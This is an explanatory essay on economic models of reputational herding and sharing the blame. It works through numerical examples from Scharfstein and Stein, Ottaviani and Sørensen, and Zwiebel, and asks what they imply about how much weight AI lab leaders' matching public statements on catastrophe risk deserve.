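# Sharing-the-blame herding models and how well they fit AI leaders' statements on catastrophe risk

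## What sharing the blame means and what has to be checked

Economists use sharing-the-blame models to explain why people whose ability is uncertain copy one another. A manager loses less reputation for a mistake that everybody else also makes than for one he makes alone, so a manager who cares about his reputation may follow the others even when his own evidence points the other way. The standard version is in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990). In that model, managers mimic each other's investments and ignore substantive information of their own, which is wasteful for society but can be rational for a manager worried about his standing in the labour market.

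The same reasoning might apply to lab leaders, meaning the chief executives, or equivalent heads, of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They see unreleased systems and internal test results that outsiders do not, so when several of them say similar things about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, their agreement could be evidence about the risk. But they may also say similar things because they would rather not stand out. Five matching statements are much stronger evidence than one if each leader reports what they know, and about as strong as one if four of them copied the first. In the theory, copying could spread either alarm or calm, depending on which view came first.

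### Failing conventionally

The idea is older than the models. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was describing an investor who buys for the long term with money that committees, boards or banks manage. Such an investor looks rash because he departs from average opinion. Success only confirms the general belief that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, he gets little mercy.

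That sentence goes further than the sharing-the-blame models, which require only that a mistake hurt a person's reputation less when others make it too. They do not require a lone success to be worse for reputation than a shared failure. Still, Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, name the remark as the motivation for Scharfstein and Stein's model.

A better-known passage in the same chapter compares professional investment to a newspaper competition in which entrants guess which faces the other entrants will find prettiest. Those investors follow average opinion for a different reason. They expect to profit from the price, and they would do it even if nobody were watching.

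### The terms, on one example

Suppose a couple wants to buy a house and asks two surveyors, one after the other, whether the foundations are sound. The condition of the foundations is the *state*, the fact that the surveyors are judging but don't yet know when they speak. Each surveyor's inspection gives him a *private signal*, which is evidence that only he has. Surveyors come in two *types*, which Scharfstein and Stein call *smart* and *dumb*. A smart surveyor gets signals that carry information about the state, while a dumb one gets noise. The couple is the *evaluator*, who forms an opinion of each surveyor and uses it to decide whom to hire or recommend. A surveyor's *reputation* is the probability the couple assigns to his being smart.

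The evaluator updates a surveyor's reputation by Bayes' rule, comparing how likely a smart surveyor and a dumb one were to get the observed result and raising the probability of the type more likely to get it. For example, in a group of 100 surveyors, half are smart. The smart ones are right 80 per cent of the time and the dumb ones 50 per cent. Once the condition of the foundations is known, 40 smart surveyors and 25 dumb ones turn out to have been right, so a surveyor who was right is smart with probability 40/65, or about 62 per cent. Ten smart surveyors and 25 dumb ones were wrong, so a surveyor who was wrong is smart with probability 10/35, or about 29 per cent. From a starting reputation of 50 per cent, being right raises a surveyor's reputation by about 12 percentage points and being wrong lowers it by about 21.

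The calculation requires that the couple be unsure of the surveyor's type, because an evaluator who is already certain will attribute any mistake to bad luck. It also requires that the condition of the foundations eventually become known, because otherwise the couple can't tell whether the surveyor was right.

Suppose the second surveyor hears the first one say "sound" while his own probing suggests the opposite. Suppose also that fresh plaster sometimes hides damage and fools every competent surveyor in the same way, whereas incompetent surveyors err at random. The signals of competent surveyors are then *correlated*, meaning that they agree with each other more often than the state alone would explain. Two surveyors who are wrong together therefore look rather like competent people whom the plaster misled, while one who is wrong alone looks like a guesser. *Sharing the blame* is the smaller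 loss of reputation for an error that others made too. The second surveyor engages in *reputational herding* if he says "sound" against his own evidence to protect his reputation for ability.

In an equilibrium, no surveyor gains by changing his behaviour. It is a *separating equilibrium* if each surveyor's verdict reveals what he found, and a *pooling equilibrium* if a surveyor gives the same verdict whatever he found, so that the couple learns nothing from it.

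### Other routes to the same statement

Surveyors can also copy each other honestly, when they care only about being right and not about their reputations. A surveyor who does not know his own type should expect his reading to be correct 65 per cent of the time, the average of 80 and 50. The example assumes that sound and failing foundations are equally likely at first and that the readings are independent given the true state. The first surveyor reports his reading. The second does the same, unless his reading contradicts the first verdict, in which case the two cancel and he tosses a coin. If both have said "sound", a third surveyor whose own reading is "failing" should still put about 55 per cent on "sound", because her reading cancels the first surveyor's and the second verdict is weak evidence for "sound". She therefore says "sound" and believes it is the more likely answer. She would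 have said the same with either reading, so the next surveyor learns nothing about her reading from her verdict. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

In an *informational cascade*, people copy others because they think others' choices are better evidence than their own information, with no concern for reputation. Abhijit Banerjee described this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Banerjee called it "herding", but Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, prefer "cascade" because economists use "herding" for several different things. Unanimity produced by a cascade can be very weak evidence that the choice is right. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, calculate that when each person's signal is right 55 per cent of the time, the cascade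 settles on the wrong choice 43.4 per cent of the time. A person deciding alone would be wrong 45 per cent of the time.

People can also agree without copying each other. If a crack runs up the front of a house, every surveyor will mention it. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and give the example of investors who all sell their shares after a rise in interest rates. This kind of agreement is sound, but five people who agree because they have read the same test result provide only one piece of evidence.

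An outside observer sees matching statements in every case, but the speakers' beliefs differ. A surveyor in a cascade believes his verdict and would give the same one anonymously, while a reputational herder might well say something else in private. Their choices alone may not show which kind of copying is happening. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that either kind can occur without the other, and that the two lead to identical decisions in one special case, with independent two-valued signals and suitable payoffs. Bikhchandani and Sharma are similarly pessimistic about inferring motives from trading data. One approach they suggest is to check whether a theory's assumptions hold for the people in question. This looks more workable for lab leaders, who are few and whose statements are hard to compare.

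### From managers to lab leaders

The assumptions concern managers and investments, so they need translating first.

| Element | In Scharfstein and Stein's model | For lab leaders | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Someone who invests for others | The head of a frontier AI company | Clear |
| Action | Invest or do not invest | A public statement about catastrophe risk | Doubtful: statements come in degrees |
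| State | Whether the investment pays | Whether AI causes a catastrophe | Doubtful: the speakers can influence it |
| Signal | Private evidence about the return | Unpublished test results, internal forecasts | Fairly clear |
| Evaluator | The labour market | Board, investors, recruits, officials, public | Doubtful: they may want different things |
| Penalty | A lower estimate of ability | Lost money, staff, influence or office | Doubtful: ability may not be the reason |
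| Moment of scoring | When the return becomes visible | A catastrophe, or a deadline that passes without one | Doubtful: it may never come |

The entry for the state leaves out a mismatch between the model and the AI case. In the model, as Ottaviani and Sørensen set it out, the state is independent of ability, so a smart manager judges the project's prospects more accurately but does not improve them. A capable lab leader, however, might make a catastrophe less likely. A warning might also do so by prompting others to take precautions, and the forecast can then look like a mistake because the disaster did not happen.

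The type of action also matters. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, point out that complete informational cascades need choices with steps, gaps or limits, because a person who can adjust a number slightly will reveal some of his own evidence. A lab leader who states a probability can shift it by a few points, but one who is asked to sign a single sentence can only sign or decline, so his signature reveals far less of his own evidence.

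### What a careful judge has to check

1. *Is ability uncertain, both to evaluators and to the speakers themselves?* The relevant ability is judging catastrophe risk, which is not the same as running a company well. Scharfstein and Stein assume that neither the manager nor the market knows the manager's type, and *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of models of expert advice, describes a two-expert model with the same premise. Speakers who are confident of their own ability may prefer to stand out. In Zwiebel's 1995 model of managers whom observers compare with a common standard, the very good ones do so. High standing does not free everyone, however. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, find that experts with higher reputations demand stronger evidence before they recommend a risky option, provided that a visible failure hurts more at the top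 and a success does not make up for it. Which statement about catastrophe counts as the risky one is itself unclear.

2. *Are the signals of able people correlated?* One would look for something like the plaster: a shared method or blind spot that would mislead every competent lab leader at once. Scharfstein and Stein thought their result depended on this. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that it generally does not, because a manager who wants to be right has reason to follow an informative predecessor even when signals are independent. But with independent signals, once the state is known, a colleague's identical error does nothing to excuse one's own. A judge who finds no correlation can still suspect reputational herding, though not sharing the blame.

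3. *Who penalises what: error, or isolation?* Sharing the blame needs an evaluator who draws conclusions about ability from an error and draws milder ones when others erred too. Company boards may sometimes fit. Devenow and Welch cite a 1989 finding by Randall Morck and colleagues that dismissals of top managers go with poor performance relative to the industry, rather than with the failure of a whole industry. An evaluator who punishes dissent as such, whatever the outcome, also produces uniform statements, but Hirshleifer and Teoh list sanctions on deviants as a separate cause of convergence. The speakers may also be aiming at the evaluator's existing opinion instead of at each other. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) uses "reputational herding" in that sense, for reports slanted towards what the listener already believes, and finds that the incentive can disappear when the listener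 actively selects among experts. Investors and recruits do choose between laboratories, so this could matter.

4. *Does anyone ever compare the forecast with an outcome?* In Scharfstein and Stein's model the market sees the return whether or not anybody invested. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume instead that the safe option reveals nothing, and in their model reputation then stays where it was. The evaluator in the two-expert model from *Learning from Experts* updates on the truth and on both experts' messages. Take away the truth and only the messages remain to be compared, with each other or with what the evaluator believed beforehand. A speaker may still fear looking odd, but there is no established error for which to share the blame.

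5. *Does the observed order of statements match?* In the 1990 model the first manager follows his own signal and the second copies him, so a judge needs to know who spoke first, whether later speakers had heard it, and what they thought before. Raghuram Rajan's 1994 study of New England banks gives an idea of the pattern. As Devenow and Welch summarise it, the banks held off raising their loan-loss reserves for many quarters while losses mounted, until one bank did so and almost all the others followed immediately. That fits people who find bad news cheaper to admit in company. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hirshleifer and Teoh note a similar delay and sudden rush in cascade models where people choose when to act. And a joint statement that all the signatories release on the same day has no first speaker, so the test cannot be run on it without a record of who agreed to sign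 before whom.

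## Working through Scharfstein and Stein's model

Several of these checks are assumptions of the 1990 model, and working through the model with numbers makes it easier to see what each one does.

### The set-up

Two managers, A and B, each decide whether to invest. A goes first. B sees A's decision, but not the evidence behind it, before making his own. The state is either high or low. Investing makes money in the high state and loses money in the low one, while declining earns nothing in either. Everyone starts with the same probability, α, that the state is high.

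Each manager gets a good or bad private signal. A smart manager gets a good signal with probability p in the high state and with a lower probability q in the low state. A dumb manager gets a good signal with probability z in either state. A share θ of managers is smart, and neither the managers nor the evaluator knows which ones.

The model's distinctive assumption is that two smart managers always get the same signal, so they are right together or wrong together. In every other pairing, the two signals are independent given the state. In *Reputational Herding*, a set of slides on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes smart managers as observing "a piece of the same truth" and dumb ones as observing unrelated noise. The unpredictable part of the return corresponds to the fresh plaster in the surveyors' example.

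After both managers decide, the state becomes public and the evaluator revises their reputations. Each manager wants to maximize his expected reputation. As Ottaviani and Sørensen point out, he does not care about profit, so his decision serves only as a message about his signal. In principle, a manager could decline to invest to show that he had a good signal, if the evaluator understood it that way. Scharfstein and Stein assume the interpretation that serves investors best, in which investing indicates a good signal.

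### Why the first manager tells the truth

Suppose the evaluator expects A to be honest, which means investing after a good signal and declining after a bad one. Write R(good, high) for A's reputation when his decision pointed to a good signal and the state turned out high, and likewise for the other combinations. A manager with a good signal tells the truth if

Pr(high | good) × R(good, high) + Pr(low | good) × R(good, low) ≥ Pr(high | good) × R(bad, high) + Pr(low | good) × R(bad, low).

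The left side is the reputation he can expect from investing, and the right side is the reputation he can expect from declining. For a manager with a bad signal, the corresponding inequality is reversed. Both conditions must hold for a separating equilibrium.

This example uses the surveyors' numbers again. Half of the managers are smart, smart managers' signals are right 80 per cent of the time and dumb managers' 50 per cent, and the two states are equally likely. (The figures from here on are illustrative calculations from the model's assumptions, not results that Scharfstein and Stein published.) As before, A's reputation will be 0.62 if he is right and 0.29 if he is wrong, and he expects his signal to be right 65 per cent of the time. If he reports his signal honestly, his expected reputation is 0.65 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.50. If he reports the opposite, he will be right only 35 per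 cent of the time and his expected reputation is 0.40, so he reports honestly.

This calculation can ignore B because B's decision will carry no information. If it did, B's later report could change what the evaluator thinks of A, because A's and B's signals are correlated.

### Why the second manager copies

Counting is the easiest way to see B's problem. We'll use 160 pairs of managers, 40 of each composition, and assume for now that the evaluator expects B to be honest too.

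| Pair | Both right | Only B right | Both wrong | Only B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both smart (40 pairs) | 32 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B smart, A dumb (40) | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| A smart, B dumb (40) | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Both dumb (40) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All pairs (160) | 74 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Pairs where B is smart (80) | 48 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| B's reputation | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

The last row is the row above it divided by the total for all pairs. From a starting reputation of 0.50, B loses only 0.04 if he is wrong together with A, but 0.37 if he is wrong alone. Most of this difference comes from the zeros in the first row, which are there because two smart managers never disagree. A disagreement therefore proves that at least one of them is dumb, and if A was right, B is more likely than A to be dumb. When both are wrong, 8 of the 26 pairs consist of two smart managers who were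 misled by the same bad luck.

Being right alone also does little for B. He gets 0.53, compared with 0.65 for being right in company, because the disagreement still counts against him. But being right alone is still better than being wrong in company, so Keynes's remark about failing conventionally is too strong for this example.

Now let A decline and let B get a good signal. B's truth-telling condition has the same form as A's, except that his probabilities and reputations now depend on both signals:

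Pr(high | A bad, B good) × R(A bad, B good, high) + Pr(low | A bad, B good) × R(A bad, B good, low) ≥ Pr(high | A bad, B good) × R(A bad, B bad, high) + Pr(low | A bad, B good) × R(A bad, B bad, low).

The two signals are equally reliable and contradict each other, so they cancel, and B again thinks the states are equally likely. If he invests, he is equally likely to be right alone or wrong alone, which gives him (0.53 + 0.13)/2 = 0.33 on average. If he copies A and declines, he is equally likely to be right or wrong in company, which gives him (0.65 + 0.46)/2 = 0.56. The condition fails by a wide margin. About three quarters of the gain from copying comes from the smaller penalty for a shared error, and the rest comes from the larger reward for a shared success.

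An evaluator who expects B to be honest would therefore be mistaken, and so would one who expects B to follow a contradicting signal only some of the time. Depending on how often the evaluator expects this, copying A gives B an expected reputation between 0.50 and 0.56, while contradicting A gives him 0.33. That leaves a pooling equilibrium, in which B does whatever A did. The evaluator knows this, learns nothing from B's decision, and leaves B's reputation at 0.50 whatever happens. B never contradicts A in this equilibrium, but if he did, the natural inference would be that he had a contradicting signal. His expected reputation would then be 0.33, so he copies A.

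B's reputation averages 0.50 whether he copies A or reports honestly. If he reports honestly, his signal agrees with A's in 100 of the 160 pairs, giving him an average reputation of 0.60, and disagrees in the other 60, giving him 0.33. But B knows his signal before he decides, and when it contradicts A's, he prefers the 0.50 from copying to the 0.33 from honesty. When he copies, the evaluator loses B's evidence about the project and the chance to find out how able he is.

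### How much correlation, and among whom

Identical signals are an extreme case. Suppose instead that two smart managers share a signal only some of the time and otherwise draw independent ones. If they share it half of the time and B's signal contradicts A's, B can expect 0.40 from honesty and 0.51 from copying. If they share it a tenth of the time, the figures are 0.44 and 0.46. Any correlation gives B a reason to copy, but the incentive shrinks quickly as the correlation falls, and something else could easily outweigh a gap of 0.02.

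The herding result also depends on the correlation being among the smart managers. If two dumb managers instead always got the same signal, perhaps because they read the same newsletter, and smart managers got independent ones, a shared error would be evidence that both managers were dumb. B's reputation would be 0.19 if he and A were both wrong and 0.39 if only he was wrong. He would honestly report a signal that contradicted A's. But if his signal agreed with A's, he could expect a reputation of 0.44 from reporting it and 0.52 from contradicting A, so he would have an incentive to disagree falsely instead of herding. Anyone applying the model to real people therefore has to ask whose errors coincide as well as whether errors coincide.

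### With independent signals the example ends in a tie

If all signals are instead independent given the state, B's reputation is 0.62 when he is right and 0.29 when he is wrong, whether or not the first manager made the same choice. When B's signal contradicts the first manager's, he still thinks the two states are equally likely, so following his own signal and copying both give him an expected reputation of 0.45.

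B is exactly indifferent, so honesty can be an equilibrium. Scharfstein and Stein noticed this tie and concluded that "herd behavior requires smart managers' prediction errors to be at least partially correlated". In their account, correlation breaks the tie, and managers herd because doing so lets them share the blame.

### Ottaviani and Sørensen's objection

Ottaviani and Sørensen published their critique in the *American Economic Review* in June 2000, and Scharfstein and Stein's reply, two pages long, follows it in the same issue. The critique starts from a condition that the 1990 paper imposes on the model:

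z = αp + (1 − α)q.

The left side is the probability that a dumb manager gets a good signal, before anyone knows the state, and the right side is the same probability for a smart manager. If they are equal, a manager who gets a good signal learns nothing from it about his own ability. With p, q and z fixed, the two sides are equal for only one value of α, which is one half in the example.

Suppose that everybody starts out thinking the high state is 60 per cent likely, and that the signals are independent. A still reports honestly, so if he invests, B knows that A's signal was good. If B's own signal is bad, the two cancel and B is back at 60 per cent. Declining would be right with probability 0.4 and give B an expected reputation of 0.42, while investing would give him 0.48. He therefore copies A against his own signal, even though the signals are uncorrelated. He does so only because investing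 is more likely to turn out right, since an error would hurt his reputation equally whether or not A made it too.

If A declines and B has a good signal, B again thinks the high state 60 per cent likely, but this time his own signal points to the more likely state, so he invests, contradicting A. Without correlation, the herd therefore forms only in the direction that the starting opinion favours. If signals are correlated, so that smart managers all receive the same one, B copies A after either decision. With the example's numbers, B would invest after A declines only if the high state were at least about 88 per cent likely at the outset, and at that point A would no longer report honestly. This is what Ottaviani and Sørensen mean when they concede that correlation produces a stronger form of herding in the two-signal model.

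A may also misreport his signal, even though he has nobody to copy. In the symmetric version of the model, he reports it honestly only if the starting opinion α lies between 1 minus the average accuracy of signals and that accuracy, here between 0.35 and 0.65. If α is 0.7, a lone manager with a bad signal has an expected reputation of 0.43 if he declines and 0.47 if he invests, so he invests. Ten such managers would all invest, even if they had never heard of each other. Because a shared starting opinion and a wish to look able are enough to produce unanimity, it is important to establish what opinion prevailed before anybody spoke.

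Ottaviani and Sørensen also note that the condition cannot hold for both managers. B decides after learning something from A, so odds that were even at the start are no longer even when B's turn comes. He ends up exactly indifferent only because there are two managers and two possible signals. With a longer line of managers, independent signals and even opening odds, herding is certain to start eventually. If indifferent managers tell the truth, A and B make the same decision 54.5 per cent of the time. When they do, a third manager with a contradicting signal can expect 0.50 from copying and 0.40 from honesty, so he copies, as does everyone after him. If A and B disagree, their signals cancel and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance of getting through three pairs without a herd is about 9 per cent, and the herd settles on the wrong decision 22 per cent of the time.

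Adding a third kind of signal has a similar effect, even when the odds are 50-50. Ottaviani and Sørensen let some inspections come back blank, equally often for smart and dumb managers. Suppose one inspection in five is blank, the other numbers are as before, and A invests after a good signal and tosses a coin after a blank one. The evaluator sees A invest and expects B to decline only if his signal is bad. A's decision is now weaker evidence than B's own signal, so if B's signal is bad, he puts the high state at 47 per cent and thinks the project is slightly more likely to fail than succeed. Yet investing gives him an expected reputation of 0.47, and declining gives him 0.46. The evaluator knows that an investor might have had a blank inspection, so a failed investment damages B's reputation less than a refusal that turns out wrong. B therefore invests despite his bad signal, and in the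 resulting equilibrium he ignores all three kinds of signal.

Managers in these examples herd even though nobody shares any blame, and Ottaviani and Sørensen see this as a strength of the theory. Other researchers had found that security analysts' forecast errors are correlated, and reputational herding can explain the correlation without assuming that some unpredictable factor misleads all good analysts at once.

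### Two channels

Ottaviani and Sørensen explain the difference by splitting B's expected reputation into how likely each state is and what reputation B will have in that state, given what he and A did. A's decision can affect B through either part, and they call these routes the probability channel and the payoff channel.

Each example above isolates one channel. With correlated signals and even odds, a contradicting signal leaves B at fifty-fifty, so the probability channel gives him no reason to prefer either decision. He copies because of the payoff channel, since 0.46 is better than 0.13 and 0.65 is better than 0.53. With independent signals and a 60 per cent starting opinion, his reputation in each state is the same whether or not he agrees with A, so he copies because of the probability channel alone. Informational cascades also work through the probability channel, while sharing the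 blame works through the payoff channel.

Real cases will usually involve both channels. Ottaviani and Sørensen say that in general the two interact even when signals are independent, because the evaluator's interpretation of a decision depends on what everyone already believes. An observer can still look for a difference in what B believes. If B copies through the probability channel, he thinks the common decision is at least fairly likely to be right, whereas if he copies through the payoff channel, he might think it has only an even chance of being right, or less.

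In a variant by Ottaviani and Sørensen, some signals settle the question completely, and a herd can lock in for good only if signals are correlated. If they are independent, a manager eventually gets conclusive evidence against the herd and reports it. Suppose smart managers get conclusive evidence 20 per cent of the time, dumb ones get it 15 per cent of the time, and half of managers are smart. B sees A invest and then finds proof that the project will fail. With independent signals, declining gives B a reputation of 0.57 and investing gives him 0.48, so he declines.

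If smart managers share their signals, declining gives him 0.41 and investing 0.51. B knows that the investment will fail and that everyone will see it fail, and he still does better by joining A. His proof shows that he and A cannot both be smart, and having proof is itself only a weak sign of ability, because dumb managers find it nearly as often. This time Keynes was right: a shared failure gives B a better reputation than a lone success. Ottaviani and Sørensen give the condition for this as

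(1 − r_S) × θ_A > (1 − r_D) × (r_S/r_D − 1) × (1 − θ_A),

where r_S and r_D are the chances that a smart and a dumb manager get conclusive evidence and θ_A is A's reputation. It is easier to satisfy when A's standing is high and when smart managers find proof only slightly more often than dumb ones. If smart managers found proof three times as often, at 45 per cent against 15, B would report it.

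Herding also requires correlation when the managers judge unrelated projects, because B then learns nothing from A's decision about the state relevant to his own project. Ottaviani and Sørensen doubt that this case matters much, because they see little reason for smart people's errors on unrelated questions to coincide. They find one more case in which herding does not occur without correlation, when managers already know a good deal about their own ability.

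### Managers who also care about profit

Caring only about reputation is another extreme. If B also has a stake in the return, the outcome depends on how much copying lowers that return.

In the example, if a success earns 1 and a failure loses 1, a project with contradictory signals is worth zero on average. B therefore gives up no expected profit by copying A, and no share of the profit would make him act on his own signal. If a success earns 1.5 and a failure still loses 1, the same project is worth 0.25 on average. In the 30 of 160 pairs where A declines and B has a good signal, investors would then want B to invest, but he declines.

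Suppose B values a unit of profit as much as some amount of reputation, measured from 0 (certainly dumb) to 1 (certainly smart). Honesty lowers his reputation by 0.22, from 0.56 to 0.33, and earns him 0.25 units of profit. He is reliably honest only if a unit of profit is worth at least 0.89 of reputation to him. Below 0.67 he always copies, and between 0.67 and 0.89 he sometimes invests and sometimes doesn't. The threshold for reliable honesty is much lower when smart managers' signals are weakly correlated, falling to 0.09 if they share a signal only a tenth of the time.

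So a stake in the outcome reduces reputational herding well when the herding is weak, but poorly when it is strong. It also works in only one direction at a time. When a success is worth 1.5, B harms investors by following a refusal, while following an investment is what they would want anyway. When a success earns 1 and a failure loses 1.5, the pattern reverses. After A invests, a B with a bad signal still invests, despite expecting to lose the investors 0.25.

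### Corporate investment, stock markets and decisions within firms

Scharfstein and Stein apply their model to corporate investment, the stock market and decision-making within firms. It fits some of these better than others.

Corporate investment fits the model's set-up most closely, as when two companies consider building the same kind of plant. But the return in the model does not depend on how many people invest, whereas a second plant usually lowers the profits of the first. B may therefore stay out because he fears the competition. In a stock market, A's purchase can raise the price B has to pay, and the model leaves out this reason not to follow. A fund manager who buys anyway must either expect a further rise or care more about doing what other managers do than about the return, and we can't tell which from the purchase alone.

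This complication often does not arise inside a firm. The members of a committee judge one project, their superiors watch them, and the project later succeeds or fails for everyone. If the members speak in turn, and able members tend to make the same mistakes, the later speakers repeat the first speaker's opinion. The order of speaking then matters a great deal, because the chair hears only the first speaker's evidence.

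With the example's numbers, both managers report honestly if they write down their verdicts before either knows what the other thinks, and the evaluator compares both with the outcome as before. Their signals are still correlated and B still loses 0.37 for a lone error, but he no longer knows which verdict would match A's. His best guess is that A's signal matches his own. Reporting his signal honestly gives him 0.50 on average, while reporting the opposite gives him 0.36. A also reports honestly, so the evaluator gets both signals. By the same reasoning, if the heads of several companies answered a question about risk without knowing one another's answers, their agreement would be better evidence than the same agreement among heads who answered publicly, one after another.

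## Zwiebel's model of managers judged against a common standard

*Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel 1995) describes a kind of conformity in which nobody has to go first, so asking managers separately would not stop it. Every manager already knows the industry standard and decides whether to follow it or adopt an innovation. Zwiebel shows that most managers may refuse the innovation even if it *stochastically dominates* the standard, meaning that it offers a better chance of exceeding any given level of performance.

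### Why the usual choice is easier to judge

Suppose fifty managers run similar factories with the same type of machine. A factory's profit depends on the manager's ability, on luck that affects only that factory, and on shocks that affect everyone with that machine, such as a rise in the price of spare parts. If the price of parts rises, average profit across the fifty factories falls, and an evaluator can add that loss back to each factory's result, leaving only the effects of ability and individual luck. A fifty-first manager has bought a newer machine. If his profits fall, the evaluator has no other owners of that machine to compare him with, and can't tell whether the machine or the manager is at fault.

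Economists call this kind of comparison *relative performance evaluation*. According to *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2024), contract theorists generally recommend it because it filters out shared uncertainty and makes people compete. In Zwiebel's model, it also gives the evaluator a more accurate benchmark for managers who follow the standard than for those who innovate.

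Whether a manager wants an accurate benchmark depends on two further assumptions. One is that managers know more about their own ability than the evaluator does. The other is that pay drops abruptly when performance is low, as it does when a manager loses his job. *Assessing Managerial Ability* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2017) surveys models in which a board dismisses a chief executive when it expects the company to be worth more under someone else, after allowing for the cost of the change. A manager who falls just below that cutoff loses his whole salary, so managers care a lot about which side of it they land on.

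The evidence that companies filter out shared luck is mixed. Barro and Barro (1990), studying banks, and Joh (1996), studying Japanese firms, found that executives' pay rose when their industry did well. Janakiraman, Lambert and Larcker (1992) found the same with accounting profits but the opposite with share returns. Devenow and Welch cite a link between dismissals and performance relative to the industry, which fits Zwiebel's model better.

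### An example with dismissal

The following example is a simplification and does not come from Zwiebel's paper. A manager's result is

ability + improvement + shock to everyone using the same method + individual luck.

The improvement is 0 for the standard and 0.3 for the innovation. Individual luck has a standard deviation of 1, and each method has its own shock with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so their sum has a standard deviation of 3 under either method. The owners should therefore want the innovation, which is as risky as the standard and 0.3 better on average.

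Enough managers use the standard for the evaluator to work out its shock and remove it. A manager's measured performance under the standard is then his ability plus an error with standard deviation 1. The evaluator can't remove the shock for a lone innovator, so his measured performance is his ability plus 0.3 plus an error with standard deviation 3. The evaluator dismisses anyone whose measured performance is below 0.

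| Manager's ability | Risk of dismissal with the standard | Risk of dismissal with the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 71% |
| 0 | 50% | 46% |
| 1 | 16% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 10 | near 0 | near 0 |

A manager of ability 1 doubles his risk of dismissal by adopting the better method. A shock of −2 to the standard method does him no harm, because the evaluator sees it in everyone's results. If the same shock hits the better method, his measured performance is −0.7 with average luck, and he loses his job. This is a form of sharing the blame, since the same shock hurts him less when other managers suffer it too.

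An accurate measurement will almost certainly expose the manager of ability −2, but a noisy one might not. Anyone with an ability below 0.15 reduces his risk of dismissal by innovating. The manager of ability 10 is safe whether or not he innovates, so he can innovate and gain the extra 0.3.

How many managers refuse depends on how bad dismissal is for them. Suppose a manager considers losing his job as bad as losing 10 units of performance, and otherwise values performance for its own sake. He will accept the innovation only if it adds less than 3 percentage points to his risk of dismissal. Managers with abilities between about 0.3 and 5.3 will refuse. If abilities in the industry are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, that is about 63 per cent of managers. If dismissal were only as bad as losing less than about 1.4 units, nobody would refuse.

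The standard's advantage comes from the number of managers using it. If five other managers with abilities typical of the industry also adopted the innovation, the evaluator could estimate the innovation's shock from their results, and the error would fall from 3 to about 1.4. The manager of ability 1 would then face a 17 per cent risk of dismissal, only slightly above the 16 per cent he faces with the standard, and he would adopt the innovation. So an industry can be stuck with an inferior method that most of its managers would abandon if enough others did so at the same time.

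### What the example leaves out

The evaluator in the example takes every measurement at face value. Suppose a more careful one subtracts the expected improvement of 0.3, gives less weight to a noisy result, starts from the true distribution of abilities, and dismisses a manager when his best estimate of ability is below 0. The manager of ability 1 then has an 11 per cent risk of dismissal with the standard and a 14 per cent risk with the innovation, so he still refuses the innovation, but narrowly. If average ability in the industry is 2 instead of 1, the risks become 7 per cent and 3 per cent, and the innovation is the safer choice. This happens because an evaluator who starts with a good opinion of everyone will attribute a bad result to noise if he knows that the measurement is noisy.

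Hermalin and Weisbach show how strong this effect can be when managers know no more about their ability than the market does. The manager in their model dislikes risk and cares only about his later pay, which equals the market's estimate of his ability. On average, the estimate will be the same whichever project he picks. What he can influence is how much it will vary. Before the result is known, the variance of the revised estimate is

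η / ((τ + η) × τ),

where τ is the precision of the market's starting opinion, η is the precision of the result, and precision means 1 divided by the variance. With the example's figures, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 1.8 after the standard and 1.1 after the innovation. He prefers the innovation, because it tells the market less about him. If the market can't observe how risky a project is, it gives every result the same weight, and he prefers the least noisy project. And if he can plausibly claim that no project is available, he does nothing at all.

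An uninformed manager may therefore welcome noise, whereas a manager who knows he is good enough to keep his job has reason to want accurate measurement. But the very able have the same reason if their pay keeps rising with their reputation. With the careful evaluator and an average ability of 1, a manager of ability 10 can expect an estimate of 8.2 if he follows the standard and only 3.8 if he innovates. The example avoids this problem by assuming that nobody above the cutoff cares how high his estimate is.

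The evaluator can also learn about a manager's ability from the choice of method. In the example, about 36 per cent of managers want the innovation because they are weak, and only 1.5 per cent want it because they are able. An evaluator who knew this would treat innovation as a bad sign, which would discourage able managers from innovating and give weak ones a reason to hide their weakness by using the standard. The example does not solve for a full equilibrium, in which the evaluator's beliefs about who innovates must match who actually does. Zwiebel's result, that managers of very high and very low ability are more likely to innovate than average ones, comes from the full model.

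### How the mechanism differs from Scharfstein and Stein's

| | Scharfstein and Stein | Zwiebel |
|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | B sees A's decision before making his own | Everyone knows the standard beforehand |
| Self-knowledge | Managers do not know their own type | Managers know more than the evaluator |
| Correlation | Between the signals of smart managers | Between the results of everyone using the same method |
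| Source of the penalty | Disagreement suggests that somebody is dumb | A less accurate measurement can fall below the cutoff |
| Who conforms | The second manager | Managers of middling ability |

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a shared mistake is partly a sign of ability, whereas the common shocks in Zwiebel's model affect able and weak managers equally, so the evaluator filters them out when judging ability. If able and weak lab leaders were equally prone to some common mistake, that would count against Scharfstein and Stein's explanation but not against Zwiebel's.

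Managers' knowledge of their own ability can make them more or less likely to herd, depending on the model. In Zwiebel's model, managers of middling ability conform partly because they know their own ability. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, found that managers herd if they have no private information about their ability, and "anti-herd" if they have enough of it, disagreeing with others even when that is inefficient.

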